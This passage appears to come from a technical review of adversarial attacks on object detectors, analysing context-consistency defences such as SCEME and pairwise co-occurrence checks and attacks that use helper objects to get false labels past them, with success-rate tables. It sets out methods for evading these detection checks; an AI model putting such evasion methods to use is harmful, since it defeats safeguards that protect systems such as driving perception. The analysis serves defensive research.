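1. Compute an ordinary perturbation that gives the victim object the target label.
2. Take the context profiles of the perturbed image and work out how they would have to change for the auto-encoders to reconstruct them well.
3. Adjust the pixels again, within the same budget of ε = 10, so that the image produces both the false label and the adjusted profiles.

The researchers set SCEME's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 10% of clean images. They report a fooling rate, the share of attacks that fool the detector, and a bypass rate, the share of those that also escape the check. The product of the two is the share of all attacks that do both. The figures below are for mislabelling.

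| Attack | Images | Fooling rate | Bypass rate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the check | VOC | 97.0% | 19.9% | 19.3% |
| ADC, white-box | VOC | 88.6% | 90.5% | 80.2% |
| ADC, grey-box | VOC | 88.1% | 92.3% | 81.3% |
| Ignores the check | COCO | 93.1% | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| ADC, white-box | COCO | 86.9% | 83.7% | 72.7% |

SCEME stopped most attacks that weren't designed to account for it, but few that were. Keeping its parameters secret made almost no difference. A defender who wanted a false alarm rate below 10% would have to loosen the threshold, which would let even more attacks through.

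The grey-box attacker's copy has the same architecture as the original and learns from similar images, so the experiment doesn't test attacks that use the wrong detector or a wrong idea of the check. Attacks also tended to succeed less often on images with more objects, perhaps because the attacker has to keep more of them consistent.

In two examples, ADC produced extra false detections that nobody had specified. When the researchers made the detector label a car as a TV monitor, it also labelled part of the car park as a table. When they made it label another car as a bicycle, it also detected a person on top. This suggests that a perturbation can produce something like a helper object simply because doing so helps it pass the check.

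ADC did not test SCENE-BERT or the pairwise check. An attacker can't follow gradients through a yes-or-no rule on a list of labels, but can instead choose a list that passes and try to make the detector output it. Cai, Rane and colleagues plan attacks this way without any feedback from the victim detector. They advise defenders to keep updating the training data and to use more sophisticated models of context. ADC suggests that sophistication alone won't be enough, since SCEME was the most detailed of the three checks. A defender should at least test any new check against attackers who know how it works.

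### Comparing two models

Recent checks often look for disagreement between two sources instead of an implausible scene. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* compares an object detector with a segmentation model, which outlines each object, on the same driving image. An object counts as consistent if both models report it in the same place with the same label. The score works out as

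$$C = \frac{2\,N_{\text{both}}}{N_{\text{det}} + N_{\text{seg}}}$$

where $N_{\text{both}}$ is the number of consistent objects and the other two terms are the numbers that each model reports. A low score raises an alarm. Against attacks with ε = 16 on one of the two models, every one of 30 model pairs had an AUC above 0.85, and the best reached 0.999.

This check also worked fairly well against attackers who knew about it. They attacked both models at once and added a term to make the outputs agree. The average score in one such test was 0.52, compared with 0.91 for clean images and about 0.1 for an attack on the detector alone. The AUC was still 0.95 when the attackers gave agreement the most weight.

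But these attacks corrupted the output for the whole image. A targeted attack on one object is much harder to detect with this score. Suppose both models report the same ten objects, and an attacker changes one label in the detector's output. Nine objects still match, so C is 0.9, almost the same as the average for clean images. The researchers warn that even a threshold of 0.75 would cause false alarms, and this attack would score well above that. A defender could flag individual mismatches instead, but the two models sometimes disagree even without an attack.

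### Vision-language models as checkers

A vision-language model, which takes images and text together, could in principle judge whether a scene makes sense without a table of pairs. In *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) asked such a model to "build a scene graph" from a camera image, meaning a list of relations such as "the van is in front of the truck". They built a second graph from laser (LiDAR) measurements using geometric rules, then compared the two. In a simulated scene, an attacker had moved a van in the LiDAR data while keeping it aligned with the camera's bounding boxes. The graphs disagreed about where the van was relative to a truck, which exposed the attack.

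This feasibility study used a clean camera image. If the attacker perturbs the image, the vision-language model receives the same perturbed pixels as the detector. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) notes that attackers have made faint perturbations that transfer across vision-language models and prompts, and that text in an image can make some of these models mistake an object for whatever the text names. To protect the models themselves, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, flag adversarial images from the pattern of a model's responses to many prompts. They report that this still works reasonably well on kinds of attack absent from training.

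Vision-language models also have trouble with the kind of scenes a context checker has to judge. *ORIC* (2025) took 50 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present and changed the object in each question to either a present one that didn't suit the scene or an absent one that did. GPT-5 and three smaller models did well on the original questions but struggled with the new ones. A checker with this weakness might accept a false label because it suits the background, or reject a real object because it doesn't. The test is small, and newer models may do better.

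Some defences run the same model several times. *VALD* (2026) compares a vision-language model's answers across slightly altered copies of an image and keeps what the answers have in common. For one noisy photograph of two motorcycles, the model described three in most of the copies, so the final description also had three. Agreement between the answers is evidence that an image was not attacked only if an attack would affect some copies and not others.

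### Consistency over time

Video gives the defender more to compare than a single image does. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) trained a network on images from three overlapping cameras at two successive moments to recognise blur, electromagnetic interference and perturbations that add ghost objects. They report that it detected these attacks better than existing methods in simulated driving. The network learned from labelled examples of the same three attacks, so the results are weaker evidence of how well it would detect a perturbation that changes only one label.

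*FlyTrap* (2025) evaluated two earlier checks, PercepGuard and VOGUES, on systems that follow a target with a camera. PercepGuard, which tests whether a tracked object moves as its label would suggest, raised few alarms during normal tracking but many under the basic version of the attack. VOGUES also raised many alarms under attack, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of fooling a detector in every frame with one fixed pattern.

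Checks that compare frames over time are weaker when the error is stable. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) found that errors caused by adversarial patches lasted 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames on average in three driving systems. The researchers conclude that filtering over time is ineffective. That seems too strong, since tracking objects for longer could still reveal the change. Comparing only neighbouring frames, however, would mostly miss the error because the same wrong output repeats. Cai, Rane and colleagues tested their attacks on single photographs, where there are no other frames to compare.

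## Attack plans built step by step with helper objects

Cai, Xie and colleagues introduced helper objects in an attack they posted in December 2021 and presented at the AAAI conference in 2022. The attacker, who gets a little feedback from the victim detector, starts with the victim object alone, adds one helper at a time, and stops as soon as the detector reports the target label. As Cai, Rane and colleagues point out, the victim detectors in these tests ran no context check. A helper is therefore useful here only if it makes the detector more likely to report the target label.

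### The algorithm

Suppose an image contains $m$ objects with the labels $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_m$, and the attacker wants to change $x_1$ to the target label $x_1'$. A plain targeted attack keeps all the other labels:

$$X' = [x_1', x_2, \dots, x_m]$$

A context-aware plan can change them too. It can also add objects that are not in the image, which makes $n$ larger than $m$:

$$X'_c = [x_1', x_2', \dots, x_n']$$

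The attack has five steps:

1. Compute a perturbation on the surrogate detectors for the plan that changes only the victim object, and submit the perturbed image to the victim detector.
2. If the detector reports the target label in the right place, stop.
3. Otherwise, add a helper. Draw its label at random from the target label's row of the co-occurrence matrix, so that class $c$ comes up with probability $p(c \mid x_1')$. Give this label to another object in the image.
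4. If every object in the image already has a role in the plan, invent one instead. Its distance from the victim object and its size are the means for that pair of classes.
5. Compute a perturbation for the longer plan, submit the new image and return to step 2. Give up after five helpers.

The attacker queries the victim detector at most six times, once without helpers and up to five times with them. The researchers give the range as two to six, although an attack that succeeds without helpers needs only one query. The detector returns labels and boxes but no confidence scores. The attacker uses this output only to decide whether to stop, not to choose the next helper or the direction of the pixel changes.

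The plan itself contains only labels, but a detector's training loss needs complete detections. The attacker therefore adds a box and a confidence score to each entry. The signed-gradient updates then reduce a weighted sum of the surrogates' losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha_1\mathcal{L}_1 + \alpha_2\mathcal{L}_2, \qquad \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 = 1$$

The researchers chose positive weights that balanced the two losses. They don't specify whether each new plan starts from the clean image or from the previous perturbation.

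The number of helpers the attacker has to invent depends on how many objects the test image contains, which ranges from two to six. An image with six objects already has five potential helpers, so the attacker never needs to invent any. An image with two objects has only one, so the attacker may have to invent up to four.

The distance doesn't specify a direction, so an invented chair could go anywhere on a circle around the victim object. Two invented chairs would have the same distance and size, so unless the attacker places them in different directions, their boxes will coincide and non-maximum suppression will delete one. Because the mean size is relative to the image, a small bird could also become a "table" beside a chair several times larger.

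### Turning a bird into a table

In the paper's example of changing a bird's label to "table", the photograph shows two birds, and the lower one is the victim object. In the table's row of the co-occurrence matrix, "chair" has the highest value, 0.46. The paper's diagram also shows values of 0.33 and 0.00, apparently for "person" and "bird". If the upper bird kept its label, the scene would contain a table and a bird, a pair that almost never occurs in the photographs used to build the matrix.

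| Helpers | Lower bird | Upper bird | Invented object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | table | bird | none |
| 1 | table | chair | none |
| 2 | table | chair | chair |

This sequence is favourable. The attacker draws the labels at random, so the chance that the first two helpers are both chairs is 0.46², or 21%. With five helpers, the chance of at least one chair is 95%. The paper also describes the procedure as drawing the most probable labels, but that would be a different method, because an attacker who always took the most probable label would get five chairs.

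Other examples show two ways a plain attack can fail. With RetinaNet as the victim detector and ε = 10, the researchers tried to make it label a person as a bird, but it still reported the person. They also tried to make it label a cow as a sofa, but the perturbation only hid the cow, and the detector reported nothing near it. Both attacks succeeded with helpers. The attack on the person used an extra bird, and the attack on the cow used two chairs, which replaced a person and a second cow.

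In 4 of the paper's 13 examples, at least one helper has the target label, as when a second doughnut helps turn a stop sign into a doughnut. The matrix permits this because it counts pairs of objects from the same class, and those counts can be very high for animals in herds or food in piles. A photograph of ten cows, for example, adds 45 cow–cow pairs. Such helpers fit the scene statistically, but they may work simply because they push more of the image towards the features of the target class.

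### Where the independence assumption fails

In symbols, the independence assumption behind the separate draws is

$$p(x_2', \dots, x_n' \mid x_1') = \prod_{i=2}^{n} p(x_i' \mid x_1')$$

which Cai, Xie and colleagues compare to naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each piece of evidence as independent once the class is known.

The assumption does most harm when the target label belongs to several kinds of scene. In the toy set of five photographs, the row for "person" gives bird and chair a probability of 3/8 each, and table and person 1/8 each. No photograph in the set shows a bird with furniture. But if the target label is "person" and the attacker draws two helpers, the chance of getting a bird together with a chair or table is

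$$2 \times \tfrac{3}{8} \times \tfrac{4}{8} = 0.375$$

With five helpers, the chance that the plan contains both a bird and furniture rises to 87%. A longer plan can therefore be less coherent than a shorter one, even though every helper in it suits the target. This would be less of a problem for a class such as "toaster", which appears mainly in kitchens, because the objects that usually appear with it also appear with one another.

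The draws also don't depend on any real objects that still have their true labels. If the image of two birds also contained a boat and a dog, the first plan with a helper might list a table, a chair, a boat and a dog. The boat and the dog would remain until later steps replaced them. The plan never changes the background, so the table and chair could end up in the sky.

How much this matters depends on the victim detector. If the detector responds to each companion separately, a chair may support the label "table" even with a boat nearby, but the pairwise check would reject the whole list because of a single unfamiliar pair.

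### Success rates

The experiment used the shared test described earlier, with Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as surrogates and six other detectors as victims. Cai, Xie and colleagues compared three attacks:

- The victim-only attack changes just the victim object. It uses TOG, which had outperformed two other published attacks, UEA and RAP.
- The random-helper attack also adds helpers one at a time but chooses their labels and locations at random.
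- The context-based attack chooses helpers in the way described above.

The table gives success rates in per cent for ε = 20.

| Detector | VOC, victim only | VOC, random | VOC, context | COCO, victim only | COCO, random | COCO, context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (surrogate) | 65.2 | 74.4 | 78.6 | 51.8 | 60.6 | 64.4 |
| YOLOv3 (surrogate) | 67.8 | 83.8 | 87.2 | 49.2 | 66.4 | 70.0 |
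| RetinaNet | 24.0 | 31.0 | 35.2 | 13.4 | 20.6 | 20.8 |
| Libra R-CNN | 21.4 | 29.6 | 38.4 | 11.8 | 18.8 | 22.2 |
| FoveaBox | 34.4 | 46.2 | 51.6 | 22.0 | 31.4 | 35.4 |
| FreeAnchor | 41.8 | 54.4 | 56.6 | 28.6 | 37.2 | 40.8 |
| DETR | 14.4 | 28.0 | 34.0 | 8.8 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| Deformable DETR | 37.6 | 52.6 | 58.4 | 26.8 | 39.2 | 43.2 |

The context-based attack beat the victim-only attack for every detector, dataset and budget. Over all the black-box results, the improvement ranged from 4.6 to 20.8 percentage points and averaged 12.8. The relative improvement was greatest where the plain attack was weakest. Against DETR on COCO with ε = 10, the success rate rose from 3.4% to 10.8%, or from 17 images to 54 out of 500. Even with helpers, most attacks on COCO images still failed. (Cai, Tan and Asif later compared this attack with one that balances several surrogates.)

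The researchers also plotted the success rate against the number of helpers allowed, for five of the eight detectors. The first few helpers produced most of the improvement, and the curves levelled off at four or five. The researchers suggest that too many helpers may weaken the effect on the victim object, because the perturbation budget is fixed.

The budget limits each pixel value separately, so changing pixels over a helper uses up none of the budget for pixels over the victim object. Helpers compete with the victim object only because each pixel affects many of the detector's outputs and its value can move in only one direction at a time. Any harm from this competition is also unlikely to show in the curves, because an attack that succeeds with two helpers stops there and presumably still counts as a success when the limit is five.

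### How much of the gain comes from context

The random-helper attack lets us split the improvement into two parts. The table gives the mean success rate across the six victim detectors, calculated from the published results.

| Images and budget | Victim only | Random helpers | Context-based helpers | Gain from random helpers | Further gain from context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, ε = 10 | 17.6 | 26.7 | 29.2 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
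| VOC, ε = 20 | 28.9 | 40.3 | 45.7 | 11.4 | 5.4 |
| VOC, ε = 30 | 34.5 | 45.8 | 51.0 | 11.3 | 5.1 |
| COCO, ε = 10 | 10.5 | 13.9 | 17.6 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| COCO, ε = 20 | 18.6 | 27.9 | 30.4 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| COCO, ε = 30 | 21.8 | 31.4 | 34.9 | 9.6 | 3.5 |

On VOC with ε = 10, random helpers account for 79% of the improvement. Across all six settings, they account for 71%, or about 9 of the 12.8 points. The exception is COCO with ε = 10, where context contributes slightly more than half, mainly because random helpers add much less there than elsewhere.

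Context-based helpers did better than random ones in 34 of 36 comparisons against individual detectors. The two exceptions were on COCO, where random helpers led by 0.2 points (one image out of 500) against DETR with ε = 20 and by 1.6 points against FreeAnchor with ε = 30. Context-based helpers led by only one image against RetinaNet on COCO with ε = 20. Their largest lead was 8.8 points, against Libra R-CNN on VOC with ε = 20.

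With 500 images, a success rate near 30% has a standard error of about 2 points, so many of the individual differences could be due to chance. The 36 comparisons are also not independent, because they share images and surrogates. Still, they favour context so consistently that a small benefit is probably real.

Random helpers were rarely suitable by chance. If the researchers drew labels evenly from VOC's 20 classes, five draws would include a chair 23% of the time, compared with 95% for draws from the table's row. With COCO's 80 classes, five even draws would include any particular class 6% of the time. Context still helped less on COCO, by an average of 3.2 points compared with 4.3 on VOC, even though random draws would be less likely to include a suitable class there.

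Cai, Xie and colleagues present the comparison with random helpers as further evidence for using co-occurrence, location and size. The comparison supports using the three together, but it cannot show how much each one contributes, because the random-helper attack changes both labels and locations. For example, a random box may land on top of the victim object. Cai, Rane and colleagues later found that attacks succeed less often when an object very close to or overlapping the victim object gets any label other than the target label. Some of the further gain may therefore come from keeping invented helpers at a distance rather than from matching table with chair.

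### From context to transfer

Cai, Xie and colleagues hypothesise that perturbations built around a suitable context transfer better to unseen detectors. The argument needs four premises:

1. A detector's output for one object depends on the other objects in the image.
2. Suitable companions can make a detector report a class that is not there.
3. Perturbed pixels can take the place of real companions in the victim detector.
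4. The surrogates and the victim detector depend on companions in similar ways.

There is good evidence that detections depend on other objects, although the dependence varies widely between classes. In *Analysing object detectors from the perspective of co-occurring object categories*, Nemes and Jordan (2018) painted all the objects of one class grey in COCO images and measured the effect on every other class. With people painted grey, Faster R-CNN kept only 35% of its average precision for snowboards and 49% for toothbrushes, but it kept 97% for buses when cars were painted grey. These figures don't isolate the effect of the missing objects, because a grey shape next to an object may disturb a detector in other ways. The results also suggest that helpers should work much better for some target labels than for others, but the published results for the attack average over all targets, so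 this is untested.

The pixels outside an object's box matter less than those inside it. *Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) searched COCO images for minimal sets of pixels that were enough on their own for a detector to report the object. About 62% of these sets extended outside the object's box. But simple changes to the outside pixels removed YOLOv11's detection only 3.3% of the time, compared with 7.8% for the inside pixels. For the transformer detector RT-DETR, both figures were 0.1% or less. Each image had a single detected object, so the outside pixels were mostly background, which an attack plan does not specify.

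The evidence that companions can produce a false label is weaker. Most experiments on context measure whether a detector finds a real object. In Zlotnikov and colleagues' tests, unfamiliar backgrounds mainly caused missed objects, and false detections became less common. Gairola and colleagues' results also suggest that typical companions do little to raise a detector's score. As the number of companions in their synthetic scenes rose from zero to four, Co-DINO's average precision fell from 90.8 to 85.5 with typical companions and from 87.9 to 77.3 with atypical ones.

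A few observations do support the attack's use of context. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) notes that scene correlations can lead detectors to give absent objects high scores in places where they typically appear. When Rosenfeld and colleagues copied objects within a photograph, a cow's foot near a television was labelled a "remote", and part of a plant near a person's hand was labelled a handbag or a cup. Nemes and Jordan found that Faster R-CNN's precision for snowboards fell less when the snowboards were grey than when the people were. The detector apparently still reported a snowboard from only a grey outline and a nearby person. These cases suggest that context can decide between labels when an object's own appearance is ambiguous. This may apply to a perturbed bird that already looks slightly like a table to the detector.

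Whether perturbed pixels can replace real companion objects depends on how well the helpers transfer to the victim detector. Cai, Xie and colleagues report how often the victim object gets the target label but not how often the helpers are detected. As a rough guide, suppose each helper is detected independently at a rate of 17.6%, the victim-only success rate for VOC with ε = 10. Five helpers would then produce 0.9 detections on average, and in 38% of images none would be detected. The real detection rate may be higher, since the attacker often samples common classes such as "person", which may be easier to produce. A perturbation could also create some chair-like features without producing a detected chair. But it is hard to attribute an attack's success to the planned scene without knowing how much of that scene the victim detector reported.

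The eight detectors in the attack experiment probably learned similar associations between objects, since all were trained on the same COCO images. Nemes and Jordan found that Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2 relied most on companion objects for largely the same classes, including snowboards, toothbrushes, knives and baseball bats. They conclude that this dependence comes more from the dataset than from the detector's design. A victim detector trained on other images might not share these associations.

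More recent evidence for shared associations is less direct. Zlotnikov and colleagues calculated how strongly each object class is associated with each type of scene according to five detectors, and compared the results with those from a sixth, YOLO-World. The correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.78. But competent detectors would agree even if they ignored context, because boats really are more common in harbours than in kitchens.

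The attack results give little evidence that context is especially useful for transfer. Choosing helpers by context instead of at random raised the mean success rate by 3.6 points on the two surrogates and by 3.8 on the six victim detectors. The gain is proportionally larger on the victim detectors, where success rates are lower, but the similar gain in points on the surrogates suggests that suitable helpers make the target label easier to produce in general.

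### Other explanations for the gain

Random helpers might work by strengthening the perturbation across the whole image. Both attacks can change every pixel by up to ε, so helpers don't increase the amount of change allowed, but they could make the changes more consistent. In the victim-only attack, the surrogates already report the other objects as the plan requires, so the loss does little to move distant pixels steadily in one direction. When the plan gives those objects false labels too, more pixels probably change in the same direction at every step and reach the limit. This could weaken the victim detector's evidence for the true label across a larger part of the image.

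Rosenfeld and colleagues give an example in which the background changes an object's label without containing any meaningful objects. YOLOv3 labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. The researchers blanked out everything except the cat, and the label changed to "cat". When they then added random noise outside the cat's box, the label changed to "dog".

Another possibility is that the helpers work by removing the real context. If a second bird makes the detector more confident about the first, giving the second bird any false label would remove that support, and a random label would do this about as well as a suitable one. Context would then explain part of the gain from random helpers too, but the co-occurrence matrix would be mostly unnecessary. This would also fit Gairola and colleagues' finding that unsuitable companions reduce detection while suitable ones don't improve it.

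Part of the gain may come from extra attempts rather than from the helpers, since both helper attacks had up to six attempts at each image and the victim-only attack had one. If each step continued from the previous perturbation, the helper attacks also had more rounds of optimisation.

The smaller advantage of context-based helpers over random ones also has other possible explanations. Draws from the co-occurrence matrix favour common classes, and a small perturbation may more easily make the surrogates predict these. If the loss for the helpers falls quickly, more of the later updates can go towards the victim object. When the target class tends to appear in groups, the matrix also favours helpers with the target label, which random draws from 80 classes would seldom select.

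Further comparisons could separate these explanations. An attacker could use the same number of helpers in every attack and make only one attempt. Drawing labels by their overall frequency would test whether common classes are enough, and using the matrix row of an unrelated target would test whether matching the target matters. Another version could make the other objects vanish instead of relabelling them, removing the real companions without supplying new ones.

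## Choosing one plan without feedback from the detector

The attack with helper objects depends on seeing the victim detector's output after each attempt. Many attackers can't see this output, and those who can may attract attention by repeatedly submitting similar images. Cai, Rane and colleagues considered a harder problem in a March 2022 paper for CVPR. Their attacker perturbs the image once, submits it and never learns the result. The victim system also runs the pairwise check on the full list of objects it detects. An attack succeeds only if the detector gives the victim object the target label and the whole list passes the check. The consistent success rate is the share of attacks that meet both conditions.

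The attacker has to choose every label in the plan in advance. Several plans may suit the target label, but some label changes are much easier to produce than others. The researchers therefore combine the co-occurrence matrix with a second table of how often each change works on the surrogate detector.

### The success probability matrix

The researchers call this table the perturbation success probability matrix. Its entry

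$$M_{\mathcal{C},\varepsilon,\alpha}(i,j)$$

is the probability that an object of class $i$ ends up with label $j$ when the attacker uses the perturbation algorithm α with budget ε against the surrogates $\mathcal{C}$. To estimate it, the attacker takes training images that contain class $i$, attacks the surrogate with $j$ as the target label, and counts the successes. The victim detector plays no part in this.

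The co-occurrence matrix depends only on a set of images, but this one also depends on the surrogate, the algorithm and the budget, so changing any of them requires a new matrix. The VOC experiments used two surrogates and five budgets, so they needed ten matrices. VOC's 20 classes allow 380 changes from one class to another, and COCO's 80 classes allow 6,320. If the attacker tried each change on 100 objects (a made-up number for illustration), one matrix would require 38,000 attacks for VOC and 632,000 for COCO, each with up to 50 gradient steps.

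Even then, the entries would be rough estimates. With 100 attacks, an entry near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and an attacker who always picks the highest entry will tend to pick overestimates. Each entry also averages over objects of many sizes and poses, so the matrix assigns a distant car and a nearby one the same chance of becoming a boat. The attacker could instead try several plans on the surrogate with the actual image, which would account for the objects in it. The researchers did not compare the matrix with this simpler approach.

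### The selection algorithm

The algorithm starts from the list of objects in the image, the target label $t$ and a co-occurrence threshold η:

1. Put the target label in the plan for the victim object.
2. Collect the set $T$ of all labels that appear with the target label more than η times in the training images.
3. For each other object, choose the label in $T$ that has the highest success probability for an object of that class.

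Suppose a photograph shows a bicycle, a motorbike and a bus, and the attacker wants the bicycle to become a dog. In the VOC co-occurrence matrix that Cai, Rane and colleagues print, the entries for dogs with motorbikes and with buses round to 0%, so the attacker should probably relabel both vehicles. Dogs do appear with people, sheep and sofas. To keep the example small, let these be the only labels in $T$, with these invented success probabilities:

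| Object | person | sheep | sofa |
|---|---|---|---|
| motorbike | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| bus | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

The algorithm picks "sheep" for the motorbike and "sofa" for the bus, so the plan is "dog, sheep, sofa". But the entries for sheep and sofas also round to 0%. If no training photograph shows them together, the check will reject the image even when all three changes work.

The printed algorithm compares each helper with the target label but never compares the helpers with one another. The paper calls the resulting plan context-consistent, but this is guaranteed only if there is just one helper or all the helpers receive the same label. Cai's 2024 doctoral dissertation, *Learning to Attack, Protect, and Enhance Deep Networks*, reprints the algorithm with the same condition.

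The gap could matter a good deal. In the VOC matrix, 14 labels (including "dog" itself) have an entry of at least 1% with "dog" in at least one direction. Of the 91 pairs of different labels in this group, 30 have entries that round to zero in both directions. If those are true zeros, two helper labels drawn independently and uniformly from the 14 would clash 31% of the time, and longer plans would clash more often.

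The results suggest clashes were rarer than this in practice. When the researchers drew helper labels at random from the allowed set, with ε = 50, 90.0% of attacks on the surrogate succeeded and passed the check. Dogs appear in more kinds of scene than most VOC classes, and rounding hides some rare pairs, but the code may also have been stricter than the printed algorithm.

### Three ways to rank plans

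Cai, Rane and colleagues list three rules for choosing among the permitted plans. The attacker can maximise the success probability for each object separately, the average over all objects, or the lowest probability in the plan. They use the per-object rule for simplicity.

With the printed algorithm, this choice makes almost no difference. Each helper's label comes from the same set $T$, whatever the other helpers receive. Choosing the best label for every object therefore also gives the highest possible average and the highest possible minimum. (The rule for the lowest probability can leave ties.)

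The rules come apart once the helpers also have to suit one another. In the example, "sheep" and "sofa" are no longer allowed together, so no plan gives both vehicles their best label. These are the two strongest plans that remain:

| Motorbike | Bus | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| person | sofa | 0.675 | 0.50 |
| sheep | person | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The average favours the sofa plan, because the bus is easy to turn into a sofa. The worst-case rule favours the plan with the sheep, because none of its changes is as likely to fail as the weakest one in the sofa plan. Which rule is better depends on what happens when a change fails. If the motorbike keeps its label, it would probably clash with the dog, so one failed change can spoil the attack. If the motorbike disappears from the detector's output instead, it can't clash with anything.

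None of the rules gives extra weight to the victim object, although the attack succeeds only if the victim gets its new label and can succeed without the other objects getting theirs. The matrix also treats the label changes as separate events, while the attack has to produce all of them with one perturbation.

### Results on VOC

The main test again used 500 VOC images. The attacker computed every perturbation on a single surrogate, with steps of 2 and at most 50 iterations. Any object whose box had an IoU of at least 0.3 with the victim object also received the target label. The table gives consistent success rates in per cent for ε = 10, with Faster R-CNN as the surrogate.

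| Attack | Faster R-CNN (surrogate) | RetinaNet | Libra R-CNN | FoveaBox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels for all objects | 30.4 | 13.8 | 15.6 | 17.8 |
| Victim object only | 48.2 | 14.8 | 14.0 | 20.2 |
| Labels that suit the target, drawn at random | 65.2 | 21.0 | 23.8 | 24.2 |
| Labels that suit the target, chosen with the matrix | 70.6 | 23.2 | 27.4 | 28.2 |
| Few-query attack, one earlier query | 58.4 | 21.6 | 23.8 | 27.8 |
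| Few-query attack, two earlier queries | 70.4 | 27.0 | 29.6 | 34.2 |
| Few-query attack, five earlier queries | 85.2 | 35.8 | 40.2 | 46.2 |

The few-query attack adds one helper after each failure. Its success rates are cumulative, so an attack that works on the second attempt also counts in the later rows of the table. The version with no earlier queries changes only the victim object, and the table labels it accordingly.

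The mean success rate on the three victim detectors was 15.7% with random labels, 23.0% with labels chosen to suit the target, and 26.3% with the matrix. Each attack had only one attempt, so extra attempts can't explain the gain, though they might for the 2021 attack. Even with the matrix, roughly three quarters of the attacks failed.

The benefit of the matrix is small but consistent. The researchers also used Libra R-CNN as the surrogate and tested budgets of 20, 30, 40 and 50. Most of the individual differences could again be due to chance, but the matrix helped in all 30 comparisons on victim detectors, by 2.6 points on average, though these comparisons share images.

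This doesn't quite show that the matrix works by finding easy changes. Its probabilities depend only on an object's class, so two chairs in the same image always receive the same helper label. Random draws would often give them different labels, which creates more chances for a clash. So the matrix may help partly by making the plan less varied. Drawing one random label per class, instead of one per object, would separate these effects.

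According to the paper's abstract, the zero-query attack outperforms up to three rounds of the few-query attack. The results support this only in some settings. The version with the matrix beat the few-query attack's second attempt in 24 of 30 comparisons and its third attempt in 10. Of those 10, 9 used Faster R-CNN as the surrogate and ε of at least 20, and none used ε = 10.

Larger budgets helped much more on the surrogate than on the victim detectors. At ε = 50, the attack with the matrix succeeded 92.6% of the time on the surrogate, Faster R-CNN, but only 51.2% on RetinaNet, 61.6% on Libra R-CNN and 56.8% on FoveaBox. At that budget, the attacker could produce almost any planned scene on the surrogate, so the remaining failures were mostly failures to transfer. The matrix helps only indirectly with these because it records successes on the surrogate.

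### COCO images and JPEG compression

Cai's dissertation also includes results on COCO images and on JPEG-compressed VOC images. JPEG compression discards fine detail, so a defender may compress incoming images to try to remove the perturbation. The table gives the mean consistent success rate on the same three victim detectors, again with ε = 10 and Faster R-CNN as the surrogate.

| Attack | VOC | COCO | VOC after JPEG |
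|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels for all objects | 15.7 | 14.1 | 11.7 |
| Victim object only | 16.3 | 13.7 | 12.7 |
| Suitable labels, drawn at random | 23.0 | 17.2 | 17.0 |
| Suitable labels, chosen with the matrix | 26.3 | 19.4 | 17.4 |
| Few-query attack, five earlier queries | 40.7 | 29.7 | 30.5 |

On COCO, suitable labels had a smaller advantage over random ones. Against RetinaNet without the matrix, attacks with suitable and random labels both succeeded 14.2% of the time. In the dissertation's reported figures for COCO, the zero-query attack with the matrix beat the third attempt of the few-query attack in only 1 of 15 comparisons, and the version without the matrix never did. The dissertation's text nevertheless describes the zero-query attack as outperforming up to three attempts on COCO too.

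Cai concludes that the attack is resilient to JPEG compression. This seems fair for large budgets, as the mean rate with the matrix at ε = 50 fell only from 56.5% to 48.9%. At ε = 10, compression removed about a third of the successes and nearly all of the benefit of the matrix. The test used a quality setting of 95 out of 100, which is very light compression. A defender could compress images more heavily, though this would somewhat reduce the detector's accuracy on clean images.

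### Are the baselines fair?

Relabelling every object at random often fails a pairwise check. In the VOC matrix, only 88 of the 190 pairs of different classes have an entry of at least 1% in either direction. A random plan for two objects would therefore pass about half the time, and a plan for five would pass only if all ten pairs did. On the surrogate, raising the budget from 10 to 50 increased the success rate from 65.2% to 90.0% with suitable labels, but only from 30.4% to 34.0% with random ones. The check was evidently stopping the random plans even when the perturbation worked.

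Random labels did better on the COCO surrogate, reaching 55.2% at ε = 50. COCO's training set is more than 20 times the size of VOC's, so a larger share of its class pairs probably appears together at least once. Random labels would then be more likely to pass the check by chance, which would also explain why suitable labels help less.

The victim-only attack is a better comparison because it leaves the rest of a real scene alone. Using the matrix to choose suitable labels beat it by about 10 points on VOC and 6 on COCO at ε = 10. The published rates don't show how much of this gain came from relabelling the victim object more often and how much from passing the check more often.

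The few-query baseline is also weaker than it could be. Cai, Rane and colleagues present it as the earlier attack, but it draws helper labels evenly from the set $T$, whereas Cai, Xie and colleagues drew them in proportion to co-occurrence. For a dog, proportional sampling would choose "person" 44% of the time instead of 7%, and "person" appears with every other class in the VOC matrix. Two helpers drawn this way would clash about 4% of the time, compared with 31% for even draws. The original sampling might have widened the few-query attack's lead.

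The 2022 comparison did not include an even simpler plan, giving every object the target label, which always satisfies the pairwise check. *GLOW* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this plan in a zero-query attack on COCO images with ε = 10, using Faster R-CNN as the surrogate and the transformer detector DETR as the victim. The test used three sets of target labels, which differed in how closely the labels were related to the objects in the scene.

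| Plan | Least related targets | Middle | Most related targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim object only | 4% | 7% | 12% |
| Random labels | 4% | 9% | 15% |
| Context-based labels (2021 method) | 7% | 13% | 17% |
| Target label for every object | 9% | 15% | 20% |

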